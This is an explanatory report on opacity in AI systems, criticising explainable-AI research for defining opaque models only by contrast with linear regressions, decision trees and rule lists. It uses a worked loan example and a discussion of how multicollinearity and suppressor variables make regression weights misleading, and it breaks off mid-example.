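# Opacity in AI systems, and why comparison with linear regression and rule systems does not define it

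## Black boxes and the simple models they are compared with

Opacity, in artificial intelligence (AI) research, is a barrier that keeps someone from knowing or understanding something about a system. Transparency is the absence of such a barrier for a given person and purpose. An opaque system is usually called a "black box". Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, use the term for any formula that is too complicated for a human to understand or that its owner keeps secret. Opacity matters in practice because, as Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, computer programs already approve lines of credit, filter job applicants and predict for courts which offenders will reoffend.

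Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field that tries to make opaque AI systems understandable. Researchers in the field mostly explain what they mean by an opaque system by contrasting it with older, simpler models that they consider transparent, such as linear regressions, decision trees and sets of rules. These are the baseline models in this report. Judging the contrast requires knowing what each kind of model does with its inputs.

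### One loan application, four models

A fictional loan applicant earns $40,000 a year, spends 30 percent of her income on existing debts and has made two late payments in the past two years. The lender will approve the loan only if she is at least 80 percent likely to repay it in full.

A linear regression answers with a weighted sum. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, write the general form as y = a₀ + k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ, where the x's are the inputs, the k's are their weights and a₀ is a starting value. With income in thousands of dollars and debt in percent, the lender's version might be:

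chance = 70 + 0.5 × income − 0.4 × debt − 4 × late payments

The applicant's total is 70 + 20 − 12 − 8 = 70 percent, and the lender refuses. The sign and size of a weight give the direction and strength of its input's effect, so a third late payment would lower her total by four points whatever her income. But a plain sum has no upper limit, so someone with the same debts and late payments but an income of $150,000 would get 125 percent. Logistic regression avoids this by passing the sum through an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 100 percent. FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit scores, trains its credit models with logistic regression and, as Lipton reports, cites interpretability as a reason.

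A rule list is a series of if-then statements. The computer checks them in order, and the first one that fits decides the case:

1. If there are four or more late payments, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if debts take more than 40 percent of income, refuse.
3. Otherwise, if there are two or more late payments and income is below $50,000, refuse.
4. Otherwise, lend.

The applicant passes the first two rules and fails the third.

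A decision tree also uses a series of questions, but each answer determines which question comes next. The applicant has made more than one late payment, so the next question is whether she earns at least $60,000. (If she had made one or none, other questions would have followed.) She earns less, so the next question is whether her debts take more than 20 percent of her income, and they do. The path ends at a "leaf", which holds a record of the past borrowers who gave the same answers. Of those 50 borrowers, 34, or 68 percent, repaid, and the lender refuses her again.

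The last model is a small neural network, with three inputs, two intermediate "hidden units" and one output. It works on rescaled inputs: income in hundreds of thousands of dollars (0.4), debt as a fraction (0.3) and late payments in tens (0.2). Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of all three, adds a constant, and puts out zero if the result is negative. The output takes a weighted sum of the two units:

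unit A = 1.5 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3

unit B = −1 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.7

output = 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.7 + 1 = 0.9

The same S-shaped curve as in logistic regression turns 0.9 into 71 percent, and so the network's answer is also a refusal.

The network consists of eleven numbers and uses only school arithmetic, but none of those numbers alone gives the effect of a late payment, because late payments enter the calculation twice. They raise the estimate through unit A and lower it through unit B. For this applicant, unit B has the greater effect, so a third late payment would lower her estimate from 71 to 69 percent. For the borrower with $150,000, the sum in unit B is negative, so the unit outputs zero and a third late payment would raise the estimate slightly, from 99.3 to 99.4 percent.

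### Training, and what it leaves behind

A computer finds a network's weights by training, which means searching for the version of the model that best fits a set of past cases. The lender's past cases would be old loans, each with its three inputs and whether the borrower repaid (1) or not (0). A "loss" measures how wrong a model is on one case. A common choice is the squared error. If the regression gives a borrower a 0.70 chance of repaying and she repays, the loss is (1 − 0.70)² = 0.09, and if she defaults, it is (0 − 0.70)² = 0.49. Training looks for the model with the lowest average loss.

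Training a linear regression provably arrives at a single best solution. Training a neural network typically starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps, each of which should reduce the loss a little. Lipton notes that these methods work well in practice, but that nobody can guarantee in advance that they will work on a new problem.

Experts wrote the rules of many early AI systems, but an algorithm can also find rules in data. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a list of three rules produced by an algorithm called CORELS. The list uses a person's age and number of past crimes to predict whether they will be arrested again. It looks like a rule of thumb that someone might have made up. According to Rudin, it is as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool widely used in American courts that needs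 more than 130 inputs.

*Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* (Facchini and Termine, 2022) lists three main components of any machine-learning system: the training data, the training procedure, and the learned model, which is the function that training produces. In the loan case, these are the file of old loans, the search for a low loss, and the eleven numbers. Someone may know one of them without knowing the others. The lender could publish the eleven numbers but keep its customers' records private, or explain its training procedure in full without publishing the numbers.

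The same division holds for the largest systems. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The training data came to 15.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the training procedure included a new method for adjusting the weights, and the learned model had 1 trillion parameters, the general term for numbers like those that make up the loan network.

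Its successor is larger still, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), about 250 billion times as many as the loan network has. Reading one parameter per second, nonstop, would take a person almost 89,000 years. The model uses only some of its parameters at each step, 104 billion according to NVIDIA, but reading those would still take about 3,300 years. Much of its arithmetic, like the loan network's, consists of weighted sums with simple operations in between. The inputs are different in kind, however, because income and debt mean something on their own, whereas a reader learns very little from a single token in a long text.

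### What explainable AI set out to do

People wanted AI systems that could explain their answers long before the current models existed. Expert systems, the first commercially viable AI, stored knowledge as symbols, and *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) attributes their intelligibility to a chain of reasoning that a person could follow from premises to conclusion. Gunning and Aha are more critical in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019). They write that these early systems could print a trace of their inference steps, but that a summary of a system's inner workings was often not enough for users, and that the systems handled real-world complexity poorly.

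The abbreviation XAI goes back to van Lent and colleagues in 2004, according to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and it caught on after DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, adopted it. DARPA launched a four-year XAI programme in May 2017. Its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* page says the programme aims to produce more explainable models without giving up much predictive accuracy, and to enable users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The intended users were people doing a job, such as an intelligence analyst deciding whether to act on a system's recommendation. Gunning and Aha therefore did not think that measuring the model alone could show whether an explanation was good. The programme planned experiments in which people did a task with full, partial or no explanations, and researchers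 measured their satisfaction, their understanding of the system, their performance and whether they trusted the system when they should.

Other authors add further aims. Mumuni and Mumuni include fairness, safety, accountability and the correction of errors. The 2026 paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* keeps DARPA's focus on well-placed trust and adds recourse, a person's ability to contest a wrong decision. Rudin and colleagues point out, however, that a model people can understand may well lead them to distrust it, and that this is part of its value.

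Lipton traces these aims to a gap between what training optimises and what people want from a system in use. His example is a model, studied by Caruana and colleagues, that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withheld the treatment that kept these patients alive. Testing the model's accuracy on past records would not have exposed the problem, because the prediction was right for those records.

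### Readable models and post hoc explanations

XAI researchers pursue these aims in two ways. One is to build a model that people can read. Rudin and colleagues treat this as a change to training, which then has to minimise

average loss + C × interpretability penalty

and may also have to obey fixed limits on the form of the model. The constant C settles how much accuracy the designer will give up for readability. For the lender's rule list the penalty could be the number of rules, so that a fifth rule would have to prevent enough errors to justify its place. What makes a model readable varies with the subject. For a table of loans it helps to use few inputs, but an image classifier that looked at only a few pixels would hardly be easier to understand.

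The alternative is a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training without changing the model. It may be a text that justifies an answer, a picture of what a network has learned, or a set of similar past cases. It may also be a local explanation, which covers the model's behaviour only near one case. One well-known method, by Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a small linear model to the larger model's behaviour around that case. Applied to the loan network, it would show that near the applicant's position each extra thousand dollars of income adds about 0.8 points, each extra percentage point of debt subtracts about 1, and each late payment subtracts about 2. She could use that information, but it would be wrong for the borrower with $150,000, for whom the effect of a late payment has the opposite sign. The explanation is itself a linear regression, so the method explains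 the network by substituting a baseline model for it.

Rudin thinks that post hoc explanations should not be used for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that matched the original model everywhere could replace it, so any explanation that is needed alongside the model must be wrong somewhere. An explanation can also give the same answers as the model for different reasons. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear approximation of COMPAS, found that the approximation depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems not to be linear and may use race only indirectly, through its correlation with age and criminal history. Outsiders cannot check because the formula is secret. Lipton is more favourable to post hoc methods, which let people learn something about a model without making it less accurate, and he notes that people may be doing much the same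 when they explain their own decisions. He also warns that a method tuned to please its audience can produce plausible but misleading explanations.

Researchers also dispute whether anyone needs the unreadable models. Gunning and Aha see a tension between accuracy and explainability and illustrate it with a graph on which deep learning ranks highest for performance and decision trees highest for explainability. They call the graph "notional", and Rudin complains that it isn't based on data. She finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on tables of meaningful inputs, such as loan records. Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks currently perform better on images, sound and text, but maintain that designers can make these networks interpretable too.

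### The problem with the comparison

The two camps in these disputes disagree about what to do with black boxes, but they largely agree on which models are clear. Mumuni and Mumuni, for example, name rule sets, decision trees and linear models as the most interpretable family and call deep neural networks opaque. A reader can use such a list to sort systems, but not to learn what a person fails to know or understand when a system is opaque, or whether that is the same thing for the applicant, the lender and the engineer who trained the model. Facchini and Termine complain that the field identifies opaque systems by contrasting them with supposedly non-opaque ones, and so leaves the concept of opacity unexplained.

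## How explainable AI defines opacity by comparison

Facchini and Termine criticize what they call the "received view", that opacity is a property a system has in itself. On this view, a system is opaque because it is complex and "sub-symbolic", which means it computes with numbers that stand for nothing in particular instead of with symbols such as "two late payments". They think that most XAI researchers hold this view without stating it, and they quote two surveys of the field as evidence.

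### Which models count as transparent

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) write in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* that the field recognises "a small set of existing interpretable models", namely decision trees, rules and linear models. They define interpretability as the ability to explain something in terms that a human can understand, and a black box as a model whose reasoning humans cannot understand. Neither definition specifies which terms are understandable, so in practice the list of models determines this. The survey's explanations of entire black boxes also depend on the list, because each is a simpler model, such as a tree or a set of rules, that imitates the black box.

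The other survey titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2020), sorts eleven families of models in a table. Six are listed as transparent and not needing post hoc explanations: linear and logistic regression, decision trees, rule learners, nearest-neighbour models (which judge a new case by the most similar past cases), generalised additive models (which add up one curve per input) and Bayesian models (which link variables by probabilities). The other five, listed as needing such explanations, are ensembles of many trees, support vector machines and three kinds of neural network.

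Such lists have changed little since. Mumuni and Mumuni's 2025 survey lists the same core models, and *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), a survey on radio communication, calls linear models, additive models and trees "simple and self-explanatory". Some recent authors are more careful. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) includes only "sparse" regressions, which use few inputs, and "shallow" trees, which apply few tests in a row.

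*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives an example of a decision tree that is unclear. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose income is higher than their expenses. The linear formula income − expenses > 0 expresses this in one line. A standard tree can only compare each amount with a fixed number ("Is income above $40,000?"), so it needs many small steps to approximate the sloping line between approvals and rejections. According to the paper, the resulting if-then rules are no more informative to a human than the weights of a neural network.

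The lists of transparent models also disagree about support vector machines, which separate two groups of cases by the widest possible gap. *Explainable AI* (2021) lists them as transparent and says they have simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency, but Barredo Arrieta and colleagues find that they have none of the three.

### Three tests of transparency

The terms "simulatability", "decomposability" and "algorithmic transparency" come from Lipton, who wanted researchers to say exactly what they mean when they call a model interpretable. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from its inputs and parameters in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if researchers understand how its training procedure behaves, for example because they can prove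 that the procedure finds a single solution.

The loan regression and the loan network from the previous section can serve as test cases. A third could be a regression with 50,000 inputs instead of three, where each input is a detail of the applicant's bank history and has its own weight.

| Model | Simulatable? | Decomposable? | Algorithmically transparent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan regression, 3 inputs | Yes: three multiplications | Yes: one weight for each input | Yes: one best solution |
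| Loan network, 3 inputs | Yes: eight multiplications and a curve | No: each hidden unit mixes all three inputs | No: the result can depend on a random start |
| Regression, 50,000 inputs | No: almost six days per applicant | Only if every input means something | Yes, given enough past loans |

The six-day estimate is based on ten seconds per multiplication and no breaks. Both regressions have a single best solution only if no input merely repeats what the others contain.

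The small network is more simulatable than the large regression but less algorithmically transparent, so which one is more transparent depends on the test. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because large ones can be less transparent than compact neural networks. He admits that "reasonable time" in the simulatability test is vague, but thinks that human limits keep the vagueness within a few orders of magnitude. A model with trillions of parameters fails that test on any reading of the phrase.

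A decision tree can count as transparent or opaque depending on whether a person wants to follow one decision or the whole model. A balanced tree with a million leaves applies only about 20 tests to each applicant. A person can follow one applicant's path but can't keep the whole tree in mind.

Lipton also argues that choosing between a linear and a deep model often means choosing between algorithmic transparency and decomposability. Deep networks tend to work on raw inputs, which people recognise, while linear models often need heavily processed inputs to be equally accurate. He cites his own work on clinical records, where linear models approached a neural network's performance only by losing decomposability. But his definition of decomposability also covers parameters and calculations, and a deep network with recognisable inputs still fails on those. His argument therefore shows that a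 linear model can lose its advantage in decomposability, but not that the network gains one.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues adopt Lipton's terms but change their meaning. They arrange the terms as levels, so that every simulatable model must also be decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The loan network is a counterexample, since a person can work through it in a couple of minutes although it fails the other two tests. They do consider size in their text, where a network with a single unit counts as simulatable and a very long set of rules does not. But their table classifies whole families of models, whereas Lipton's tests apply to individual models. In the table, every multi-layer network fails all three tests, however small it is, while a regression "too complex to be analyzed without mathematical tools" stays in the transparent group.

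### The argument against the comparison

Set out in steps, Facchini and Termine's objection runs as follows:

1. XAI researchers pick out opaque systems by comparing them with a list of models that they consider transparent.
2. A list of examples does not state what its members have in common, so it does not explain what an opaque system lacks.
3. People find the same system transparent in one context and opaque in another, so opacity is not a property that the system has in itself.
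4. The usual ranking seems natural because most XAI researchers are computer scientists. They want to understand how a system works inside and to check that it is reliable, and both are easier with simple symbolic models.
5. What "opaque" means therefore depends on the purposes, background knowledge and cognitive abilities of the stakeholders, the people who build, use, check or are affected by the system.

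The two surveys do acknowledge that explainability depends on the user, but this hardly affects how researchers classify models. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define explainability only relative to "a certain audience", yet their table has no column for the audience. Guidotti and colleagues say that it matters how much a user knows and how much time they have, because someone facing an imminent disaster needs a simpler explanation than someone deciding on a loan. But they report that few of the works they reviewed took users' expertise into account, and that none ran real experiments on how long people need to understand an explanation. Some measured the model's size instead, using the number of non-zero weights in a linear model, the depth of a tree, or the number of conditions in a rule. Nobody can tell from these counts whether a regression with 20 weights is clearer than a tree five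 questions deep.

The complaint that a list gives no criterion is therefore sound. Researchers who rely on the list alone cannot settle the dispute over support vector machines. If they rely on Lipton's tests, belonging to a listed family no longer guarantees that a model is transparent. Authors who try to draw a line based on size draw it differently. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) says that a tree with a depth of two or three is "still comprehensible". *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) would still accept an ensemble of only a few trees. *Towards Explainability of Machine Learning Models in Insurance Pricing* (2020) points out that people who call linear models or trees interpretable are silently assuming "only a handful of predictors".

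The claim about computer scientists is weaker. Facchini and Termine offer it as a possible explanation and give no evidence for it. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues list managers, regulators and the people affected by decisions among the audiences for XAI, and a refused loan applicant may want to know how the system works as much as an engineer does. Even if the ranking arose from one profession's interests, it may still be correct.

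### A neuroscientist and a biologist

Facchini and Termine support the claim that verdicts change with context with two cases. The first is research on human vision, where, they say, scientists regard deep neural networks as more transparent than rule-based or symbolic models. The networks simulate the high-level processes involved in seeing and also show how something built roughly like a brain could carry them out. Facchini and Termine cite Cichy and Kaiser's *Deep neural networks as scientific models* (2019) for this.

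Scientists may well have good reason to prefer the more complex model here, but it helps them understand vision, not the model itself. A neuroscientist would find its weights as hard to read as anyone else would, and would have as much difficulty explaining why the network mistook a particular cat for a dog. Someone who holds the received view can accept everything in the case and still say that the symbolic model is easier to follow.

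In the other case, which is imaginary, a molecular biologist wants to understand how mutations in the genome lead to a disease. She has a decision tree and a neural network that both predict the disease. Facchini and Termine expect her to find the two models equally opaque, because neither reveals the mechanism.

She would be right that the tree doesn't explain the disease, but she could know exactly what the tree does, for example that it predicts illness for patients with one mutation and without another. Not explaining the disease doesn't make the tree opaque, any more than a bus timetable is opaque because it doesn't explain how engines work. The tree is also probably more helpful to her than the network, because it shows her which mutations it relies on, and she could test those in the laboratory. With the network, she would first need a post hoc method to find out which mutations matter.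 Lipton mentions using interpretable models to generate hypotheses for experiments, but warns that the associations they find need not be causal.

Both cases compare how much models reveal about something else, such as the brain or a disease. Facchini and Termine later call this problem link opacity and treat it as logically independent of the difficulty of understanding the system itself. But if the two are independent, the received view could be wrong about link opacity and still be right about the difficulty of understanding the system.

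Better evidence for their claim would keep the question about the model the same and change the person or the presentation. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues provide some. They note that non-experts may need visual aids even for a linear or logistic regression, which is hard to reconcile with the "not needed" in their own table. They also cite a study in which people estimated outcomes correctly in 10 percent of cases when they received the results as probabilities, and in 46 percent when they received them as natural frequencies ("34 out of 50 borrowers repaid" instead of "68 percent"). How well people understand a result therefore depends on more than the model that produced it. But the study did not compare simple models with complex ones, so it doesn't show that the usual ranking ever reverses.

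In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote also ties opacity to purposes, but makes a more modest claim. He argues that opacity in medicine is a problem insofar as it may prevent a model from working beyond the cases it was built on, or prevent clinicians and machines from making good decisions together. Someone can agree with this and still think that opacity itself is a fixed property, which does harm in some settings and not in others.

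### What the simple models have in common

The best defence of the comparison is that people can use a concept correctly before they can define it. People identified gold by pointing to samples for thousands of years before chemists knew what distinguishes a gold atom, and chemists needed the samples to find out. XAI researchers could likewise treat linear models and trees as agreed samples of transparency and study them to work out a definition. Some decisions don't require a definition. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) advises analysts to start with a linear regression or a tree because a complex model is often no more accurate, and analysts can follow that advice without a theory of opacity.

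The defence works only if the samples share something that makes them transparent, and small size is not enough. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), which defends simple models, counts as simple any model that fits on an index card or a piece of paper. The eleven numbers of the loan network would fit on an index card, but a reader can't tell from them at a glance what a late payment does.

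Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, examines what people understand when they understand a simple model. He considers only the function that a trained model computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs, and sets aside how training produced the function and whether it is true of the world. In his account, people understand a function to the extent that they can tell how a change in the input would change the output, or can predict the function's general behaviour from a picture or a formula.

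A linear regression allows this because the same change in an input always has the same effect on the output. Once the loan applicant knows that a late payment lowers her score by four points, she knows that it lowers every other applicant's score by the same amount. The effects also add up, so she can consider each input separately. Räz describes this as understanding from the bottom up.

A tree works from the top down, dividing all possible applicants into groups and giving everyone in a group the same answer. From her leaf, the applicant learns that people like her get 68 percent, but she learns nothing about people on another branch. She can understand the tree because a short series of yes-or-no questions describes each group. A tree that is too large loses this advantage, so Räz counts only small trees as highly interpretable.

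He finds no mathematical property that explains both cases. Linear functions are smooth and always go in one direction, while a tree's output jumps between values and may go up and down. The only functions that belong to both families are constant ones, like a lender's rule that gives every applicant the same 70 percent. Linear models and trees therefore resemble jade more than gold. People long identified jade by its samples too, until mineralogists discovered that the samples belonged to two different minerals.

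Räz then considers how much of this still holds in more flexible models. A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve. In the lender's version, the estimate might rise steeply as income increases to $60,000 and hardly at all after that. An extra thousand dollars of income no longer has the same effect at every income level, but its effect still doesn't depend on debts or late payments, so a person can look at the curves one at a time.

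His other example, multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), builds its function from pieces that are zero on one side of a chosen value and follow a sloped straight line on the other. It can also multiply these pieces, so the effect of one input can depend on another. A person can still sort the result into parts by how many inputs each involves, and plot at least the parts with one or two inputs.

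The hidden units of the loan network have the same bend as the pieces in MARS, but each unit bends along a mixture of all three inputs instead of a single one. Nobody can therefore sort the network's formula input by input, as they can with MARS. This describes what the network lacks more exactly than calling it complex or sub-symbolic does.

Räz says that a model generally becomes harder to understand as it gains inputs, its size grows, the effect of each input becomes less regular, and the inputs interact in more complicated ways. Deep networks, as normally used, are hard to understand in all four respects. But the four don't combine into a single score. Even a small decision tree can make many inputs interact, and people can still follow it because the interactions consist of simple questions.

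This gives Räz a partial reply to Lipton. Linear models become harder to understand as the number of inputs grows, but so does every other kind of model. Räz agrees that interpretability is several things, but not that it is ill-defined. Similarly, mathematicians prove different theorems by different methods and can still check whether a given proof works. He treats heavily processed inputs as a problem about how the model relates to the world, which he has set aside. He dismisses this problem too quickly. If the lender told the applicant that "component 7" had lowered her score by 12 points, she would know precisely how the function behaves and still have learned nothing about why she was refused.

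Räz's account answers much of Facchini and Termine's objection. It replaces the list with a description of what a person can do with each kind of model, and it explains why a typical deep network ranks lower without assuming that all networks do. But on this account, "as transparent as a linear regression" and "as transparent as a decision tree" are different standards, so anyone who uses the comparison has to say which one they mean.

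The account also allows that one person may grasp what another does not. Räz requires only that people be able to teach this grasp and check whether someone has it. In a separate chapter, *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (2024), he argues that interpretability should depend on context to some extent, but not entirely.

Räz leaves out what a model reveals about the world, which is what the neuroscientist and the biologist want to know. On that question, the usual ranking can reverse. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) compared a sparse logistic regression with a large ensemble of trees on mortality data, in a test where only age and body mass index should have mattered. As the true relationship became less linear, the regression began to rely on irrelevant inputs. The paper therefore argues for the ensemble even where both models are equally accurate, although Barredo Arrieta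 and colleagues' table lists ensembles as opaque. Räz replies to such concerns that nobody can work out how a model's predictions relate to the world without some idea of what the model predicts. If he is right, the biologist has a reason to start with the tree, even though it will not show her the mechanism.

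## What the weights of a linear regression reveal

According to Räz, a linear regression is easy to understand because a single number, the weight, describes each input's entire effect in the model. The weight is the change in the prediction when that input rises by one unit and the other inputs stay the same.

People usually read more than this into a weight. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how physicists take the size of a weight to show how important the input is, and its sign to show whether the input raises or lowers the outcome. On this reading, the weights describe the borrowers or materials being modelled as well as the model's arithmetic.

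The sizes of weights are comparable only when the inputs share a scale. The loan regression gives income a weight of 0.5 per thousand dollars. If income were measured in dollars, the weight would be 0.0005, but every prediction would stay the same. Analysts therefore standardise the data by subtracting each variable's average from its values and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values are spread. A weight of 0.3 then means that the prediction rises by 0.3 standard deviations when the input rises by one standard deviation.

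### How training sets the weights

For standardised data, the weights with the lowest average squared error are

w = C⁻¹R

Here w is the list of weights, and R lists the correlation of each input with the target, which is the outcome that the model should predict. C is a table of the correlations among the inputs, and C⁻¹ is its inverse, the table that undoes a multiplication by C. If the inputs are all uncorrelated with each other, the inverse changes nothing, and each weight is simply the input's own correlation with the target. Otherwise, a weight also depends on the other inputs. With two inputs whose correlation is r, the formula becomes

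w₁ = (R₁ − r × R₂) / (1 − r²)

w₂ = (R₂ − r × R₁) / (1 − r²)

Suppose that a northern and a southern branch of the lender each fit a regression to 100 old loans. The inputs are the borrower's income this year and last year, which have a correlation of 0.9, and the target is the share of the loan that the borrower repaid. In the northern branch, repayment has a correlation of 0.5 with this year's income and 0.4 with last year's:

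this year: (0.5 − 0.9 × 0.4) / 0.19 = 0.737

last year: (0.4 − 0.9 × 0.5) / 0.19 = −0.263

In the southern branch the correlations are 0.46 and 0.44, and the same calculation gives weights of 0.337 and 0.137.

At both branches, people who earned more last year repaid more. Yet the weight on last year's income is negative in the northern model and positive in the southern one. An analyst who read the weights as findings about borrowers would draw opposite conclusions about the two branches.

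The models are much more alike than their weights. Both pairs of weights add up to 0.474, so the models give the same prediction for anyone whose two standardised incomes are equal. Each model can also be written in terms of the average of the two incomes and the change between them:

north: 0.474 × average + 0.5 × (this year − last year)

south: 0.474 × average + 0.1 × (this year − last year)

The branches give the same weight to the level of income but different weights to a rise or fall. This also explains the negative weight on last year's income, because if two applicants have the same income this year, the one who earned more last year has had a pay cut.

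The disagreement is large because the difference between the two weights equals (R₁ − R₂) / (1 − r), and dividing by 0.1 magnifies any difference between the correlations tenfold. Most borrowers' incomes change little from one year to the next, so the old loans contain little information about how a change affects repayment. For the same reason, accuracy is a poor guide to which weights are right. At the northern branch, the northern model accounts for 26 percent of the variation in repayment, and the southern model would still account for 23 percent.

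### Inputs that nearly repeat each other

Statisticians call strong correlation among inputs multicollinearity, and they measure it with the variance inflation factor. To calculate it for one input, an analyst predicts that input from all the others with a separate regression and notes the R² of this regression, the share of the input's variation that the others account for. (Despite the letter, this is a single number and not the list R above.) The factor is

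1 / (1 − R²)

An input that the others cannot predict at all has a factor of 1. Each of the two incomes has an R² of 0.9² = 0.81 and therefore a factor of about 5.3. Sharma and colleagues derive how the factor affects a weight's variance, which measures how much the weight varies from one sample of cases to another:

variance of a weight = (unexplained variance of the target / number of cases) × inflation factor

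With 100 loans and about three quarters of the variation in repayment unexplained, each weight will typically be off by about 0.2, so the two branches could easily have got their different models from the same population of borrowers. With 10,000 loans, the typical error would fall to 0.02.

Many real data sets are worse. A common rule of thumb treats a factor above 10 as severe, and Sharma and colleagues found one of around 10,000 in data on superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a critical temperature. The task is to predict that temperature for 21,263 materials from 81 inputs. Eighty of the inputs summarize eight properties of the elements in each material, such as atomic mass and atomic radius. Each property has ten summaries, including the mean, the geometric mean and the range, and many of these are nearly equal.

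The authors set two conditions for reading physical meaning into the weights. The weights should hardly change from sample to sample, and physically similar inputs should have similar weights with the same sign. With samples of 810 materials, the regression predicted well but failed the first condition, because the weights varied across 500 resamplings by about as much as their average size, or more. With samples of 16,200, this variation shrank substantially. The model then accounted for about 74 percent of the variation in critical temperature, both in the training data and in materials it had not been trained on.

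Even so, the mean and the geometric mean of atomic mass had weights of opposite sign, although both correlate with the critical temperature in the same direction. A weighted mean of atomic radius, the input with the inflation factor of around 10,000, had one of the largest weights. The other 80 inputs account for about 99.99 percent of its variation, so it adds almost no information. The same pattern appeared in a second data set, on the movement of particles in a simulated glass-forming liquid. Its inputs included the same local properties averaged over ten different distances, and the weights switched between positive and negative from one distance to the next.

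Similar inputs may not need similar weights. The mean and the geometric mean of a set of masses differ more as the masses become more unequal, so a model that gives them opposite weights may be using that inequality, just as the northern model uses the change in income. But the superconductor data also include the range and standard deviation of atomic mass, and with so many overlapping summaries, nobody can tell from a single weight what the model has learned.

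The standard remedy is ridge regression. It adds a penalty to the loss, α times the sum of the squared weights, where the analyst chooses α. The solution becomes

w = (C + αI)⁻¹R

where I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For the two branches, it has these effects:

| α | North: this year, last year | South: this year, last year | Variation explained, north |
|---|---|---|---|
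| 0 | 0.737, −0.263 | 0.337, 0.137 | 26% |
| 0.1 | 0.475, −0.025 | 0.275, 0.175 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 0.381, 0.048 | 0.248, 0.181 | 24% |
| 1 | 0.201, 0.110 | 0.164, 0.146 | 20% |

The penalty makes the branches' weights more alike with little loss of accuracy. In the superconductor data, an α of 0.1 also made the weights more stable and removed most of their sign changes. Sharma and colleagues show that a version of the inflation factor adapted to ridge regression cannot exceed 1/(4α), which is 2.5 when α is 0.1.

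But in the north, the weight for last year's income is negative when α is 0.1 and positive when it is 0.2, though the two models differ in accuracy by only about one percentage point. Sharma and colleagues conclude that there is no fundamental reason to prefer one value of α for interpreting the weights. As α grows, the weights become proportional to the correlations in R. Ridge regression weights therefore shift gradually from measuring an input's effect with the other inputs held fixed to measuring its plain correlation with the target, and at intermediate values of α they measure neither.

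Other remedies change the inputs. Analysts can replace them with uncorrelated mixtures, such as the average and the change that replaced the two incomes above, but a mixture of 81 inputs is rarely as easy to interpret. Sharma and colleagues favour using fewer inputs. If the northern branch dropped last year's income, this year's would get a weight of 0.5, which is stable and easy to read. But that weight would also partly reflect last year's income, and nothing in the model would show this.

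Mumuni and Mumuni rank linear models among the most interpretable, but they accept that the weights are not an adequate guide when inputs are correlated. They recommend commonality analysis, which divides the explained variation among the inputs. The northern model explains 26 percent of the variation. About 10 points of that come from this year's income alone and 1 point from last year's alone. The other 15 points, more than half of what the model explains, come from the two jointly and cannot be credited to either one alone.

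Weights can even be nearly arbitrary without making the predictions much worse. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which rules that weight every input equally sometimes predicted better than fitted weights, because there were too few data to estimate the differences between weights. In the southern branch, giving both years a weight of 0.237 would explain 21.3 percent of the variation, compared with 21.5 percent for the fitted weights. The equal-weight rule is easy to follow, but its weights are not evidence that the two years matter equally.

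### Inputs unrelated to the outcome

Correlated inputs can also mislead when the sample is large and no inputs are near-duplicates. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) give the example of a disease that is equally common in both sexes and a blood marker whose normal level differs between them. Suppose the normal level is 40 for women and 50 for men, and the disease adds 10. A reading of 50 could then come from a sick woman or a healthy man. A linear model can separate them by subtracting 10 from every man's reading, so that all healthy people score 40 and all sick people score 50.

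The model now predicts perfectly, with a weight of −10 for being male. A clinician who saw this weight might conclude that men are less likely to have the disease, which is false. Sex is what statisticians call a suppressor, an input that has no relationship with the target but improves the prediction by removing unwanted variation from another input.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, brought the problem to the attention of brain researchers, who often fit linear models to recordings from many sensors and treat large weights as a map of the brain regions involved in a task. Their simplest example has two sensors. One records a brain signal s plus a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and the other records only the disturbance:

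x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

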